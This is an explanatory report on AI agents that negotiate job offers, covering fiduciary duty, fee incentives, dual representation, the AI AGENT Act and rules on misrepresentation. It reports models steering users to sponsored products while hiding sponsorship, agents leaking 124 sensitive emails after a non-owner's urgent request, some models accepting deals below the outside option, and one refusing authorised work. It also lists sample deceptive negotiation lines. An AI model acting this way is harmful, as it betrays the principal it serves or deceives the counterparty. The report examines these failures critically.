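# How an AI agent should act when it represents one side of a hiring negotiation

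## What hiring agents do, and how a job offer is bargained over

An AI hiring agent is software that acts for a job seeker or an employer in hiring. It may look for vacancies, send applications, sort applicants, conduct interviews or bargain over the salary. The job seeker or employer it represents is its *principal*, and the other side is the *counterparty*. Every agent also has a *provider*, the company that builds or runs it, and the provider's interests may differ from the principal's.

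Human agents did this work first, mostly for employers. According to *Who is Jill?* by Jack & Jill, a company that competes with recruitment agencies, these agencies charge the employer 20–30% of the new hire's base salary. A few human agents work for the job seeker instead. Fortune (2026) described one, Reverse Recruiting Agency, that edits a client's résumé and sends out 50 to 100 applications a week. It charges $1,500 a month, plus 10% of the first year's salary once the client accepts a job.

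Vendors use the word "agent" loosely. Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026) distinguishes between asking a tool to suggest something and allowing it to act. A chatbot that tells an employee what their job ought to pay is suggesting, and that use is already common. Nearly one in five employees turned to a chatbot for salary information, according to a survey by the compensation-software company Payscale, reported in *Even AI tools like ChatGPT think your employees should be making more* (DeRose, 2025). A system that writes back to the employer with a figure is acting. The difference matters because the principal can ignore bad advice, but a bad message has already reached the employer.

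### From search to acceptance

Hiring usually goes through search, application, screening, interview, offer, counteroffer and acceptance. Agents can help at each step, though they rarely do the same work for the employer as for the candidate.

Job seekers and employers can both delegate the search to an agent. Indeed's *Career Scout* recommends vacancies to job seekers based on their profiles and what they type into a chat. For recruiters, LinkedIn announced Hiring Assistant 2 in October 2026, a new version of its agent for finding and rating candidates. LinkedIn says that more than 20,000 companies used its agentic hiring products in their first year of general availability, and that recruiters review 83% fewer profiles to find qualified matches. Indeed also has an agent for employers, *Talent Scout*, which lists people who match a vacancy and drafts messages to them, so Indeed supplies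 agents to both sides of the market.

At the application step, most agents act for job seekers. In July, CareerBoom (2026) launched an Auto Apply Agent that compares new listings with a candidate's experience and preferences, then prepares and submits materials for each job. LoopCV's *AI Job Application Agent* rewrites the CV for each vacancy, adding keywords to get it past the applicant tracking system, the software employers use to store and filter applications. It also answers the employer's screening questions. LinkedIn reports that applications per applicant are 30% above pre-pandemic levels, while hiring is down 30%, and says that AI has made applying easier.

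Employers handle that volume with screening agents, which rate applicants and ask them preliminary questions. LinkedIn reports that Hiring Assistant completes its prescreening in a median of six minutes, and that applicants it rates as top matches are 2.6 times more likely to get an interview than those it rates lower. The interview figure is weaker evidence for the ratings than it seems, because recruiters presumably see them when choosing whom to interview.

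Before an interview, a job seeker's agent can run practice interviews and criticise the answers. An employer's agent can conduct the real interview, and a candidate can send an agent to attend it in their place. *Job Candidate Sends His Own AI Agent to an Interview* (Dorn, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which a candidate's agent met an AI recruiter and the two handled the salary talks badly.

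The next stage is the offer. NYU Wagner's *Negotiating Offers*, a university careers guide, treats title and other terms of employment as part of the negotiation, along with pay. Pitch N Hire's *Recruiting Basics*, a glossary from a recruiting-software vendor, advises employers to settle the approved pay band for the level, the point in the band at which to open, and the walk-away number before making an offer. MangoApps sells an offer agent that then routes a draft to the right approvers, sends it out once they agree, and logs every counteroffer. The agent asks for confirmation before it records any approval or rejection.

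Here, a counteroffer is a candidate's reply asking for better terms, though recruiters often use the word for the raise a current employer offers to someone who has just resigned. Many candidates never make a counteroffer. TopResume's *AI stops here* cites a Pew Research Center study in which 60% of employed adults had not negotiated for higher pay the last time they were hired, and mentions ignorance of the market rate and fear of losing the job as possible reasons. An agent that looks up the rate and makes the request itself removes the first obstacle and perhaps some of the second. If so, agents will lead many people to bargain who would otherwise have accepted the first offer.

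Acceptance is the shortest step and the hardest to undo. A bad search result wastes a minute of reading, but if an agent wrongly accepts terms, a candidate may resign from a job they should have kept, or an employer may pay a new hire more than existing employees in the same job.

### One product for job seekers, one for employers

Jack & Jill, a London company founded in 2024, runs one agent, Jack, for job seekers and another, Jill, for employers. According to the company's *Meet Jack*, a user talks to Jack for about ten minutes, and Jack then searches 15 million jobs a day and refines its picks as the user accepts or rejects them. When Jack finds a match among the employers that use Jill, it introduces the candidate directly to the hiring manager, without an application. The company says 230,000 professionals use Jack.

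Jack coaches users on pay negotiations, but they do the talking themselves. It shows them what similar jobs pay and gives them a plan and specific wording. In an example from the company's advertising, an employer offers $128,000, Jack advises a counter at $148,000 because "they've run 4 rounds, they won't walk", and the employer accepts. The example is not evidence of how often such a counter works.

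Jill takes a hiring team's description of a role, searches Jack's users for candidates, draws up a shortlist and handles introductions. Each candidate has a separate Jack, and each role has a separate Jill. Candidates pay nothing, and the employer pays 10% of base salary when it hires. Jack & Jill nonetheless describes Jack as "fiduciary to the candidate", which means that Jack must put the candidate's interests first.

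The employer's product goes beyond coaching. Orbis' *Let the AI negotiate the offer, within your limits* advertises an AI interviewer that can settle the salary at the end of the interview. The employer turns the feature on for individual roles and sets a private ceiling. The interviewer starts bargaining at the midpoint of the publicly posted range, and Orbis promises that it will not exceed the ceiling. The candidate never sees the ceiling and, in Orbis' words, will "experience a normal negotiation". Afterwards, only the employer receives a record, which includes the agreed amount if there is one, whether the talks reached the ceiling, and a short summary.

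So a candidate with a coach like Jack could have to bargain in person against a system like Orbis's, which has its limit fixed in advance and loses nothing by waiting. The coach's advice may well be good, but the candidate still has to say the number aloud.

### What a deal is worth to each side

Bargaining over an offer starts from what each side gets if the talks fail. Negotiation texts call this the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. A plainer name is *outside option*. *Reservation price*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, recommends finding it by listing the plausible alternatives, estimating what each is worth and picking the best. A candidate's alternatives might include another offer, the present job or more months of searching. An employer might turn to its second-choice applicant or leave the post empty for a while.

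The outside option sets the *walk-away point*, the worst terms a side would accept, which economists call the reservation value. At that point, a side is indifferent between taking the deal and pursuing its alternative, as the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School explains in *reservation point*. In simple cases, the outside option and the walk-away point are the same number, but they differ when the jobs differ in more than pay. Suppose a candidate has an offer of $112,000 in a city they dislike, and would give up $4,000 a year to avoid living there. Their outside option pays $112,000, but they would accept $108,000 from an employer somewhere better.

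The *bargaining range* is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Textbooks also call it the ZOPA, the zone of possible agreement. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark in which language models negotiate business-school cases, define it strictly: each side must do better than its outside option, because a side that merely breaks even may prefer to walk away and save itself the effort and the risk. They score each deal with two quantities, which in plain words are:

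> surplus = value of the deal − value of the outside option
>
> share = own surplus ÷ total gain

The total gain is the two surpluses added together. (Zhu and colleagues call it the "total pie".)

Suppose a candidate has another offer at $112,000 for a job that differs only in pay. The employer has posted a range of $105,000 to $140,000 and privately authorised up to $135,000, which we treat here as its walk-away point. Real ceilings are often more flexible, since a manager about to lose a good candidate over $2,000 may find the money, but an agent has to work within the authority it has been given.

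The bargaining range then runs from $112,000 to $135,000, so the total gain is $23,000 a year. The posted range is a poor guide to the bargaining range because it starts $7,000 below the least this candidate would take and ends $5,000 above the most this employer has agreed to pay.

At a salary of $120,000, the candidate's surplus is $120,000 − $112,000, or $8,000. We can calculate the employer's surplus without knowing what the hire is worth to it, because at $135,000 the employer is indifferent between hiring this person and its next-best option. Its surplus is therefore $135,000 − $120,000, or $15,000. The candidate gets $8,000 of the $23,000 total, about 35%.

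| Salary | Candidate's surplus | Employer's surplus | Candidate's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $112,000 | $0 | $23,000 | 0% |
| $120,000 | $8,000 | $15,000 | 35% |
| $122,500 | $10,500 | $12,500 | 46% |
| $123,500 | $11,500 | $11,500 | 50% |
| $130,000 | $18,000 | $5,000 | 78% |
| $135,000 | $23,000 | $0 | 100% |

The total is the same in every row because salary is the only term being negotiated. If the two sides are also negotiating start date, location or vacation, they can increase the total by trading one term for another.

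Changing the outside option affects the possible gains more than any clever argument would. If the candidate's other offer were $125,000, the total gain would shrink to $10,000, and a deal at $120,000 would leave the candidate worse off than walking away. If the other offer were $136,000, the bargaining range would be empty, and the best thing an agent could do for either principal would be to end the talks politely. Most of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested never accepted a deal worse than their outside option, but a few sometimes did. ERNIE-4.5 respected the limit 95.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.5%. The researchers suspect a bias towards closing a deal. These models are from 2025, and a simple check on the final number ought to catch the failure.

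In a real negotiation, neither agent has all the information. The candidate's agent knows about the $112,000 and has read the posted range, while the employer's agent knows about the $135,000. Each has to guess the other's figure, and much of bargaining consists of improving that guess while making the other side's less accurate. Jack's line about the four interview rounds is a guess of this kind. The employer can't recover the time spent on those rounds whatever happens, but its position is weaker because it might have to hold four more with someone else.

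An interviewer built like Orbis's would open this negotiation at $122,500, the midpoint of the posted range. A candidate who accepted immediately would get 46% of the total gain and would never learn that another $12,500 was available.

Any salary strictly between $112,000 and $135,000 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the formulas give no reason to prefer any one of them, even the equal split at $123,500. The salary they agree on depends largely on who names a figure first, how long each side holds out, and what each lets the other believe. The candidate's agent could invent a rival offer at $130,000. If the employer matched it instead of settling at $120,000, the candidate would gain $10,000 a year at the employer's expense. The employer's agent could just as easily say that $118,000 was the most the employer could pay, or decline to discuss the ceiling and wait. Any of these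 tactics might serve the principal, and an agent can use them tirelessly in thousands of negotiations at once. How hard may the agent press for its side, and what limits it?

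## Whose interests the agent serves

An agent that bargains hard is useful to a candidate only if it bargains for the candidate. The provider writes the agent's instructions, can change them at any time, and may earn its money from the employer. Human agents have mixed motives too, and the law has long had rules for them, so most writers on AI agents start with those rules.

### What a human agent owes its principal

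The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts widely rely on, defines agency as the relationship that arises when two people agree that one, the agent, will act for the other, the principal, under the principal's control. The relationship is *fiduciary*, which means the agent must put the principal's interests first.

An agent's central duty is loyalty. The Restatement requires an agent to act "for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency relationship", a rule reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. 4102. Duty of Undivided Loyalty*, a California jury instruction. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a buyer sent to get 100 widgets for $10,000. If the buyer finds them for $9,000, they can't bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference. A candidate's human agent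 would break the same rule by taking a secret bonus from the employer for keeping the salary under $120,000, even if the candidate were delighted with the job.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, list the other duties, which are easy to translate into hiring:

- **Obedience.** The agent follows lawful instructions and stays within its authority. If the candidate has said to accept nothing below $118,000, the agent can't accept $117,000 because it seems close enough.
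- **Care.** The agent works with the competence that people expect of others in the same role. Naming a salary without looking up the market rate probably falls short.
- **Confidentiality.** The agent may not reveal the candidate's rival offer of $112,000 without permission, or use it to help another client.
- **Disclosure.** The agent passes on facts that matter to the principal, such as a recruiter's hint that the budget goes higher.
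- **No second principal without consent.** The agent can't also act for the employer unless both sides have given informed consent.

An agent that breaches these duties may have to give up whatever it gained, as well as pay for the harm.

The duties are broad because nobody can write a contract that covers everything. A candidate can't say in advance what the agent should do if the employer offers a signing bonus but wants them to start two months early. The candidate also can't watch every conversation. *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors* (Sitkoff, 2013) describes the same difficulty with investment advice, where the adviser needs discretion, the client can't observe how the adviser uses it, and the law's main remedy is the fiduciary duty.

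### Why an AI agent does not owe these duties automatically

Software can't consent, so it can't enter the relationship that the Restatement defines. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), adds that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and that software has no assets to pay a judgment.

The provider does have assets, and could owe the duties instead. But Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that the common law would impose them, because agency requires the principal to control the agent directly. A user has little direct control. Cheong and colleagues point out that one company may train the model, another host it, and a third write its instructions and connect it to tools, and that the user sees almost none of this. A candidate who signs up with a job-search start-up may have no contract with the company whose model writes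 the emails.

Users who do have a contract with the AI company get little protection from it. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the four companies accepted duties of loyalty, though none expressly denied being the user's agent. They achieved much the same result by making users responsible for relying on the output and by limiting their own liability. Anthropic capped its liability at $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever was greater. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120, which is little compensation for a badly negotiated salary. Paying for a higher tier bought more usage but no additional duties to the user.

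The express denials were in the business contracts. OpenAI's agreement for business customers and developers describes the parties as independent contractors, not agents, and xAI's enterprise terms are similar. A start-up that builds a hiring agent on one of these models therefore gets no promise of loyalty from the model's developer. As Greenwood stresses, the start-up can still make its own promise to the candidate. Jack & Jill already calls Jack a fiduciary in its marketing. The survey did not cover specialised hiring products.

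### Steering and paid placement

Riedl and Desai call the central danger the *agentic loyalty problem*, in which an agent may serve the company that deploys it instead of the user. In their example, a user asks for an item at less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys it at the higher price because its company has a deal with that seller. The purchase looks fine because it meets the user's limit.

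This is why they distinguish loyalty from alignment in its usual sense of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The agent completed the task, and could have done so without lying or doing anything dangerous. In hiring, a candidate might ask for jobs paying over $110,000, and the agent might list a good match at $118,000 from an employer that pays the agent's provider for placement, but leave out a better match at $126,000.

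Models will readily steer users to benefit a provider. Cheong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues of 23 language models making commercial recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Models even promoted payday loans when the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, told them to. They did this through omission and slanted framing, without outright lies. The study did not measure how many providers of hiring agents want to steer users this way.

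The counterparty can also manipulate an agent into working against its own client, even when neither the agent nor its provider has a disloyal motive. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone who was not their owner called the request urgent. An employer could similarly write that it needs to know the candidate's current offer by five o'clock to match it. If the agent replies with $112,000, it has disclosed the most valuable number the candidate has.

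Genasci Smith and colleagues support making providers disclose who pays them, but think this isn't enough to remedy steering, because users can't judge a conflict of interest without seeing the options that the agent passed over. If the candidate saw a notice reading "some employers pay us", they still wouldn't know about the job at $126,000.

### A fee that rewards closing the deal

A provider's interests can differ from the principal's even if no employer pays for placement. The way it charges is enough.

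Take the candidate from the earlier example, who has another offer at $112,000. The employer now offers $120,000. An intermediary represents the candidate and earns 20% of the first year's salary if the candidate takes this job, and nothing otherwise. It can accept, or it can press for $125,000. Suppose that pressing has a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of losing the deal, in which case the candidate takes the other job. (The 5% is invented for the example.)

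If the intermediary accepts, its fee is $24,000 and the candidate's surplus is $8,000. If it presses:

> expected fee = 95% × 20% × $125,000 = $23,750
>
> expected surplus = 95% × ($125,000 − $112,000) = $12,350

On average, pressing for more gains the candidate $4,350 and costs the intermediary $250. The candidate risks $8,000 to gain another $5,000, while the intermediary risks a $24,000 fee to gain another $1,000.

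| Risk of losing the deal | Expected fee from pressing | Candidate's expected surplus from pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $24,500 | $12,740 |
| 4% | $24,000 | $12,480 |
| 5% | $23,750 | $12,350 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $10,400 |
| 38.5% | $15,375 | $7,995 |
| 50% | $12,500 | $6,500 |

The intermediary gains from pressing only while the middle column is above $24,000, up to a risk of 4%. The candidate gains while the last column is above $8,000, up to a risk of about 38%. Between those two levels, the intermediary does better by stopping, even though its client would do better if it kept pressing.

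Lowering the percentage doesn't fix this. At 10%, both fees halve and the threshold is still 4%. Changing who pays doesn't fix it either. The reverse recruiter described earlier charges the job seeker, but its 10%-of-salary fee creates the same incentive to close. Its monthly charge creates a different incentive, since the company earns more if the search takes longer.

A fee of 20% of the candidate's *surplus* would match the two thresholds. The intermediary would get $1,600 for accepting and expect $2,470 from pressing. But it would have to know the candidate's true outside option, which the candidate could exaggerate to reduce the fee. Sitkoff also objects that strong incentive pay may lead an adviser to chase the highest average return and ignore how much risk the client can bear. A candidate whose savings run out next month may sensibly refuse a 20% chance of losing the offer, even if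 pressing would pay more on average.

The fee can shape an AI agent's behaviour even though the agent doesn't collect it and isn't greedy. If a provider tests several versions of its agent and keeps the one that completes the most placements, it will tend to select one that settles early, whether or not anyone at the company intends this.

### One company on both sides

*Dual representation* means that one provider, or one agent, acts for both the candidate and the employer. A current example is Jack & Jill, where Jack acts for candidates and Jill acts for employers. The employer pays the 10% fee, which would be $12,000 for the $120,000 job.

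The company running both agents could learn about the $112,000 offer from the candidate and the $135,000 ceiling from the employer. A human agent who had both numbers would have a duty to tell the candidate about the ceiling, because it is a material fact, and a duty to the employer to keep it confidential. Under the Restatement, nobody may represent both clients without the informed consent of each.

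If Jack & Jill keeps Jack and Jill from reading each other's notes, the problem of the two numbers largely goes away, because Jack never sees the employer's ceiling. It is harder to keep the fee from influencing Jack. The employer pays it and may hire dozens of people through the company in a year, while a candidate may need a job once in several years. The company's advertisement about countering at $148,000 suggests that it wants candidates to believe it will push its paying customers for higher salaries. It may well do so, but candidates can't easily check.

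Consent would be informed only if the candidate knew at least who pays and when, what information can pass between the two agents, and whether the company limits how hard Jack may negotiate. A line in the terms of service saying that the company "works with employers" would not be enough. An intermediary that represents neither side has different duties.

### Who should impose the duty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to put a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. These companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use a user's data only to carry out that user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. The agent would need the user's approval before taking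 some high-stakes actions, and it seems that accepting a job should be one of them.

The proposed duty would apply only while an agent was acting with authority delegated by the user, and only within the delegated task. It would start with sectors that already have fiduciary rules, such as healthcare and finance, so hiring agents might not be covered for years.

Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts can act without waiting for Congress, because they have long recognised new fiduciary relationships by looking at the facts. With an AI system, the relevant facts are how the company markets and designs it, how it presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. If those facts establish a fiduciary relationship, the company that deploys the system owes fiduciary duties and should not be able to disclaim them in its standard terms of service.

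Marks contradicts the Stanford brief less directly than it appears, because the two rely on different law. According to the brief, the law of *agency* probably would not cover these companies, because the user lacks control. Marks relies on the wider law of fiduciaries, where trust and reliance can create the duty. On that test, the case for a duty would be fairly strong for Jack, since the company uses the word "fiduciary" and invites candidates to confide in it, and weak for a tool that only inserts keywords into a CV. But the answer depends so heavily on the facts that a candidate could not know it before suing.

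Greenwood would rather have providers accept specific duties by contract. A promise to disclose any seller's payment that influences a recommendation can be tested, while a promise to "act in good faith" is hard to check. Greenwood has built a set of tests for such specific promises. Legal software offers a precedent. Companies that serve law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent because the firms won't buy their products otherwise. Without that agreement, the firm's clients could lose the privilege that protects their communications.

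That precedent is less encouraging for job seekers than for employers. A large employer can refuse to buy an agent until the provider changes the contract, but a job seeker has to accept the provider's terms or go without the agent. If this is left to the market, employers will probably get loyal agents first.

The best-known objection to all these proposals comes from Lina Khan and David Pozen, who in 2019 criticised an earlier plan to make digital platforms "information fiduciaries" for their users. They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, so the company can't also be loyal to its users if shareholders profit when it exploits them. Andrew Tuch, a scholar of corporate law, replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users takes priority over shareholders' financial interests. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly point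 out that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them.

Tuch has the stronger legal argument, but a statute would not remove the commercial pressure that worried Khan and Pozen. The intermediary in the fee example would still lose $250 on average each time it acted in its client's interest, and the client would find it very hard to prove that the intermediary had held back. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits would not be enough, since users rarely see the breach and each loses little. A duty of loyalty would work much better alongside a fee that doesn't make loyalty less profitable.

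Khan and Pozen also objected, in Cheong and colleagues' summary, that platforms serve many users with conflicting interests and rarely receive a particular task from any of them. An agent does receive a particular task when a candidate asks it to negotiate an offer. But its provider may still serve users with conflicting interests, such as two candidates competing for the same job.

### The AI AGENT Act

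A bill in Congress, the AI AGENT Act, would write some of these duties into federal law. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

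The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint an agent to act for them there, and would stop the platforms from shutting such agents out. In return, agents would owe duties to their users. Under the June draft, an agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would, keep records that the user can see, and get the user's specific permission before handing its authority to another company's agent. Neither terms of service nor any form of user consent can waive these duties. The introduced bill also imposes duties that users cannot waive, including a bar on self-dealing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Federal Trade Commission would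 register providers and enforce the rules.

It is uncertain how much of this would apply to hiring. The draft covers consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. It might cover a candidate's agent working through a very large job site or professional network, but it wouldn't cover one that emails a 40-person company directly. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when it acts without authority, both of which would matter to a candidate whose agent accepted the wrong job.

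The wording on self-dealing also has a gap. The draft defines the "custodial user agent" as software and defines its provider separately, then prohibits conduct that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". Read literally, this doesn't cover a commission, which benefits the provider rather than the software. A court would probably read the clause to include the provider, since it would otherwise prohibit almost nothing, but Congress could simply add the word "provider".

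Davis Wright Tremaine expects that such duties could push providers away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. In hiring, that would remove the provider's reason to favour paying employers, but would not by itself give it a reason to press for the extra $5,000.

### When the agent thinks an instruction is unwise

Even a loyal agent will sometimes have to choose between what its principal wants and what seems good for them. Suppose a candidate is tired of searching and tells the agent to accept $120,000 today. Should the agent accept if it has good reason to think the employer would pay $125,000?

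The agent should tell the candidate what it knows, and then do as the candidate decides. This follows from its duties under the Restatement to disclose material facts and obey lawful instructions. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) takes a similar position on conversational AI, arguing that a fiduciary system should act as an adviser who warns and sometimes challenges the user, but should refuse only egregious requests, such as illegal or highly unethical ones. Accepting a salary $5,000 lower than the candidate might have got is far from egregious. The candidate may care more about sleeping tonight than about the money, and the agent should not overrule that preference.

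The agent must speak up when the principal seems to lack a fact that could change the instruction, especially if the next step is hard to undo. Accepting an offer meets both conditions, while choosing a Tuesday interview over a Wednesday one usually meets neither. A principal will soon ignore an agent that objects to every small choice. One clear warning is normally enough. The agent might tell the candidate that asking for $125,000 would probably succeed, that it estimates about a 5% risk of losing the offer, and that it will accept the $120,000 now if the candidate still wants it to.

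When the agent warns a candidate that pushing for more could lose the offer, it should also say what the candidate could gain. The warning is true, but an intermediary paid a percentage has an interest in giving it, so a fee like that can distort warnings as well as negotiation.

The same approach works for employers. If a hiring manager tells the agent to open at $105,000, the agent can point out that good candidates may walk away, and then open at $105,000. Opening at $115,000 without telling the manager, because the agent thinks it knows better, would be disobedience even if the hire went well.

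Many instructions leave gaps. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent has *implied authority* to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. Someone told to send a document overnight, for example, may choose the courier. An AI agent told to negotiate the salary can presumably choose when to reply and how to phrase the request, but it has to ask whether the candidate would give up remote work for another $3,000. An agent can also fail by asking too much, or by refusing tasks that its user had plainly authorised, as a model sometimes did in Greenwood's tests.

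The June draft of the AI AGENT Act handles this conflict badly. It forbids an agent to disobey its user's directions and also forbids it to cause foreseeable harm, and the user can't waive either rule. If losing a likely $5,000 counts as harm, an agent told to accept $120,000 breaks the law whether it accepts or keeps negotiating. Congress could fix this by stating that an agent may follow a lawful instruction once it has told the user about the risk.

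A warning protects the principal, who can then decide whether to accept the risk, but it doesn't protect the counterparty. If a candidate tells their agent to invent a rival offer at $130,000, the lie harms the employer, so the candidate's informed consent doesn't make it acceptable.

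## What the agent may say and what it may keep private

An agent representing a candidate may not invent a competing offer of $130,000. But an agent that answered every question fully would be of little use to the candidate, since it would have to tell the employer that the real competing offer is $112,000. Most of what an agent says in a negotiation falls between fabrication and full disclosure.

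The examples below use the same negotiation as before, in which the employer has privately authorised up to $135,000.

| Kind of statement | Candidate's agent | Employer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| False credential | "My client is a certified accountant." (They failed the exam.) | "The company made a profit last year." (It lost money.) |
| Invented rival offer | "My client has an offer at $130,000." | "Another finalist has agreed to $115,000." (Nobody has.) |
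| False walk-away point | "My client won't take less than $125,000." | "We won't pay more than $118,000." |
| Feigned enthusiasm | "This is my client's dream job." (It is their second choice.) | "The whole team loved you." (Two people were lukewarm.) |
| True but misleading statement | "Another company will decide on Friday." (The client expects a rejection.) | "Staff earned bonuses of up to $20,000." (One person did.) |
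| Refusal to answer | "I don't discuss my client's limits." | "We don't discuss the budget." |

Three standards help in judging these statements: the law of misrepresentation, which applies to everyone; the professional rules on what lawyers, who often negotiate for other people, may say; and the rules OpenAI publishes for its own models.

### What counts as misrepresentation

To prove fraud in an American court, the injured side generally has to show that the other side made a false statement of material fact, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and intended the injured side to rely on it. The injured side must also show that it reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. A *material fact* is one that a reasonable person would weigh in deciding whether to agree.

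A false credential easily meets this test. So does an invented rival offer, although people often think of it as an ordinary bargaining tactic. Whether the offer exists is a question of fact, and the employer can't easily check. If the employer raised its own offer to match, it is hard to argue that the figure was immaterial.

Promises are harder to judge because they concern the future. An employer that promises a pay review after six months and then runs out of money has broken its promise, and perhaps a contract, but it hasn't misstated a fact. If it never meant to hold the review, it has lied about its intentions, and courts can treat that as fraud. An employer's agent might make such a promise because promises help to close deals, even though no one at the company has decided whether to keep it. An agent should therefore promise only what someone with authority has already approved.

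Misstating a walk-away point usually isn't legally fraud, because courts tend to treat talk about price as posturing that a sensible negotiator wouldn't rely on. Silence is also generally lawful when each side is looking after its own interests, so neither agent has to volunteer its walk-away point.

An agent can't safely stay silent when its silence would leave an earlier statement misleading. If the candidate's agent truthfully mentions another offer on Monday and that offer expires on Wednesday, the agent has to correct the statement before the two sides agree on Thursday. Software that handles each message as a separate task could easily miss the need for a correction.

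An agent can also make false statements that nobody intended, such as adding a certificate to a CV because similar candidates have one. A candidate who never read the CV didn't knowingly lie, though a court might think it reckless to send out hundreds of unread applications. Even an innocent misstatement, if important enough, can let the other side cancel the contract. The candidate could also lose the job over the error, because most American employers can dismiss a new hire without proving fraud.

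### What lawyers may say

Lawyers' rules treat false statements of fact much more severely than false statements about a bargaining position. *Ethics for Mediation Advocates* (2018), training materials from the federal court for the Eastern District of New York, reproduces the main rule, the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which bars a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. Georgia's comment on its version of the rule adds that negotiators don't ordinarily take certain statements, which it calls "puffing", as fact. These include estimates of value and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept.

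The ABA's ethics committee considered the rule in Formal Opinion 06-439. Its test is whether the listener would reasonably take a statement as fact or only as an expression of the speaker's state of mind. Statements about negotiating goals or willingness to compromise ordinarily aren't statements of material fact.

Under this test, small changes in wording matter. "We don't want to go above $118,000" describes a negotiating goal, and a lawyer could probably say it for an employer willing to pay $135,000. "The finance committee rejected anything above $118,000" reports an event, and is false if the committee never discussed the matter. Praise can also be a factual claim. If an employer's agent has a ranked list of applicants, "You're our first choice" is a claim about that list.

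The ABA gave lawyers this latitude deliberately. According to *The Ethics of Negotiations* (Rubin, 1996), it rejected a requirement of truth in negotiations when it drafted the Model Rules. The preamble still mentions "honest dealing with others", but Rubin finds no rule that requires it. One draft would have required lawyers to reveal a client's planned fraud if it threatened someone else with substantial financial injury. The drafters removed that duty because they feared it would make the lawyer a "policeman" over the client. Rubin concludes that a lawyer can apparently lie "with impunity" about settlement authority. A lawyer who told a judge the same lie would be in danger, so Rubin argues for a single standard inside and outside court.

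These rules don't bind AI agents, but lawyers face the same problem of serving a client without cheating the other side. One important difference is that a lawyer who bluffs about a settlement figure is often talking to another lawyer, who knows that such bluffs are customary, while a candidate on the phone with an AI interviewer may never have negotiated a salary before.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

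OpenAI's default is stricter than the lawyers' rule, but a user can switch it off. Under OpenAI's public rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), a model should not by default mislead users, developers or third parties. When a model represents a candidate, the employer is a third party, so falsely stating that the candidate's minimum is $125,000 would break the default, even though a lawyer could probably do it.

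The narrower rule on omissions covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the *user's* understanding of the truth. Here the user is the candidate, so the agent has to be forthright with the candidate, including about what it told the employer. It doesn't have to tell the employer about the candidate's finances.

Explicit instructions from a developer or user override the default, but a hint isn't enough. Telling an agent to "get the best deal you can" doesn't give it permission to lie. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants to hide that its chatbot runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is that the bot isn't sure.

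A candidate could therefore tell the agent to state a false minimum. An invented rival offer would be harder to authorise, because the Spec's root-level rules, which no user can override, generally require the model to avoid breaking the law. On that reading, a model with clear instructions may bluff about its limit but may not commit fraud, which is close to what the lawyers' rules allow. OpenAI also warns that using its models to mislead others may violate its usage policies, so a start-up could get into trouble with OpenAI over an instruction that the model was right to follow.

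OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The new version organises the rules around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the order of authority is fundamentally unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles, the category that contained the honesty rule in 2025.

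One added rule is that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating, as Mowshowitz notes, so it can't have a second agent tell a lie it is forbidden to tell. Another is that it should follow relevant social norms by default, which a provider might cite to defend bluffing if bluffing is a norm in hiring. The rules are an aim, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" them.

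### "What is the least your client would take?"

The 2025 Spec ranks the ways a model can respond when a full answer would reveal something confidential. OpenAI wrote the ranking for secret instructions and dangerous knowledge, so it applies to salary negotiations only by analogy.

| Outcome, best first | Possible reply from the candidate's agent |
|---|---|
| Good answer | "My client is asking for $128,000, and this is the market data behind it." |
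| Refusal | "I don't discuss my client's limits." |
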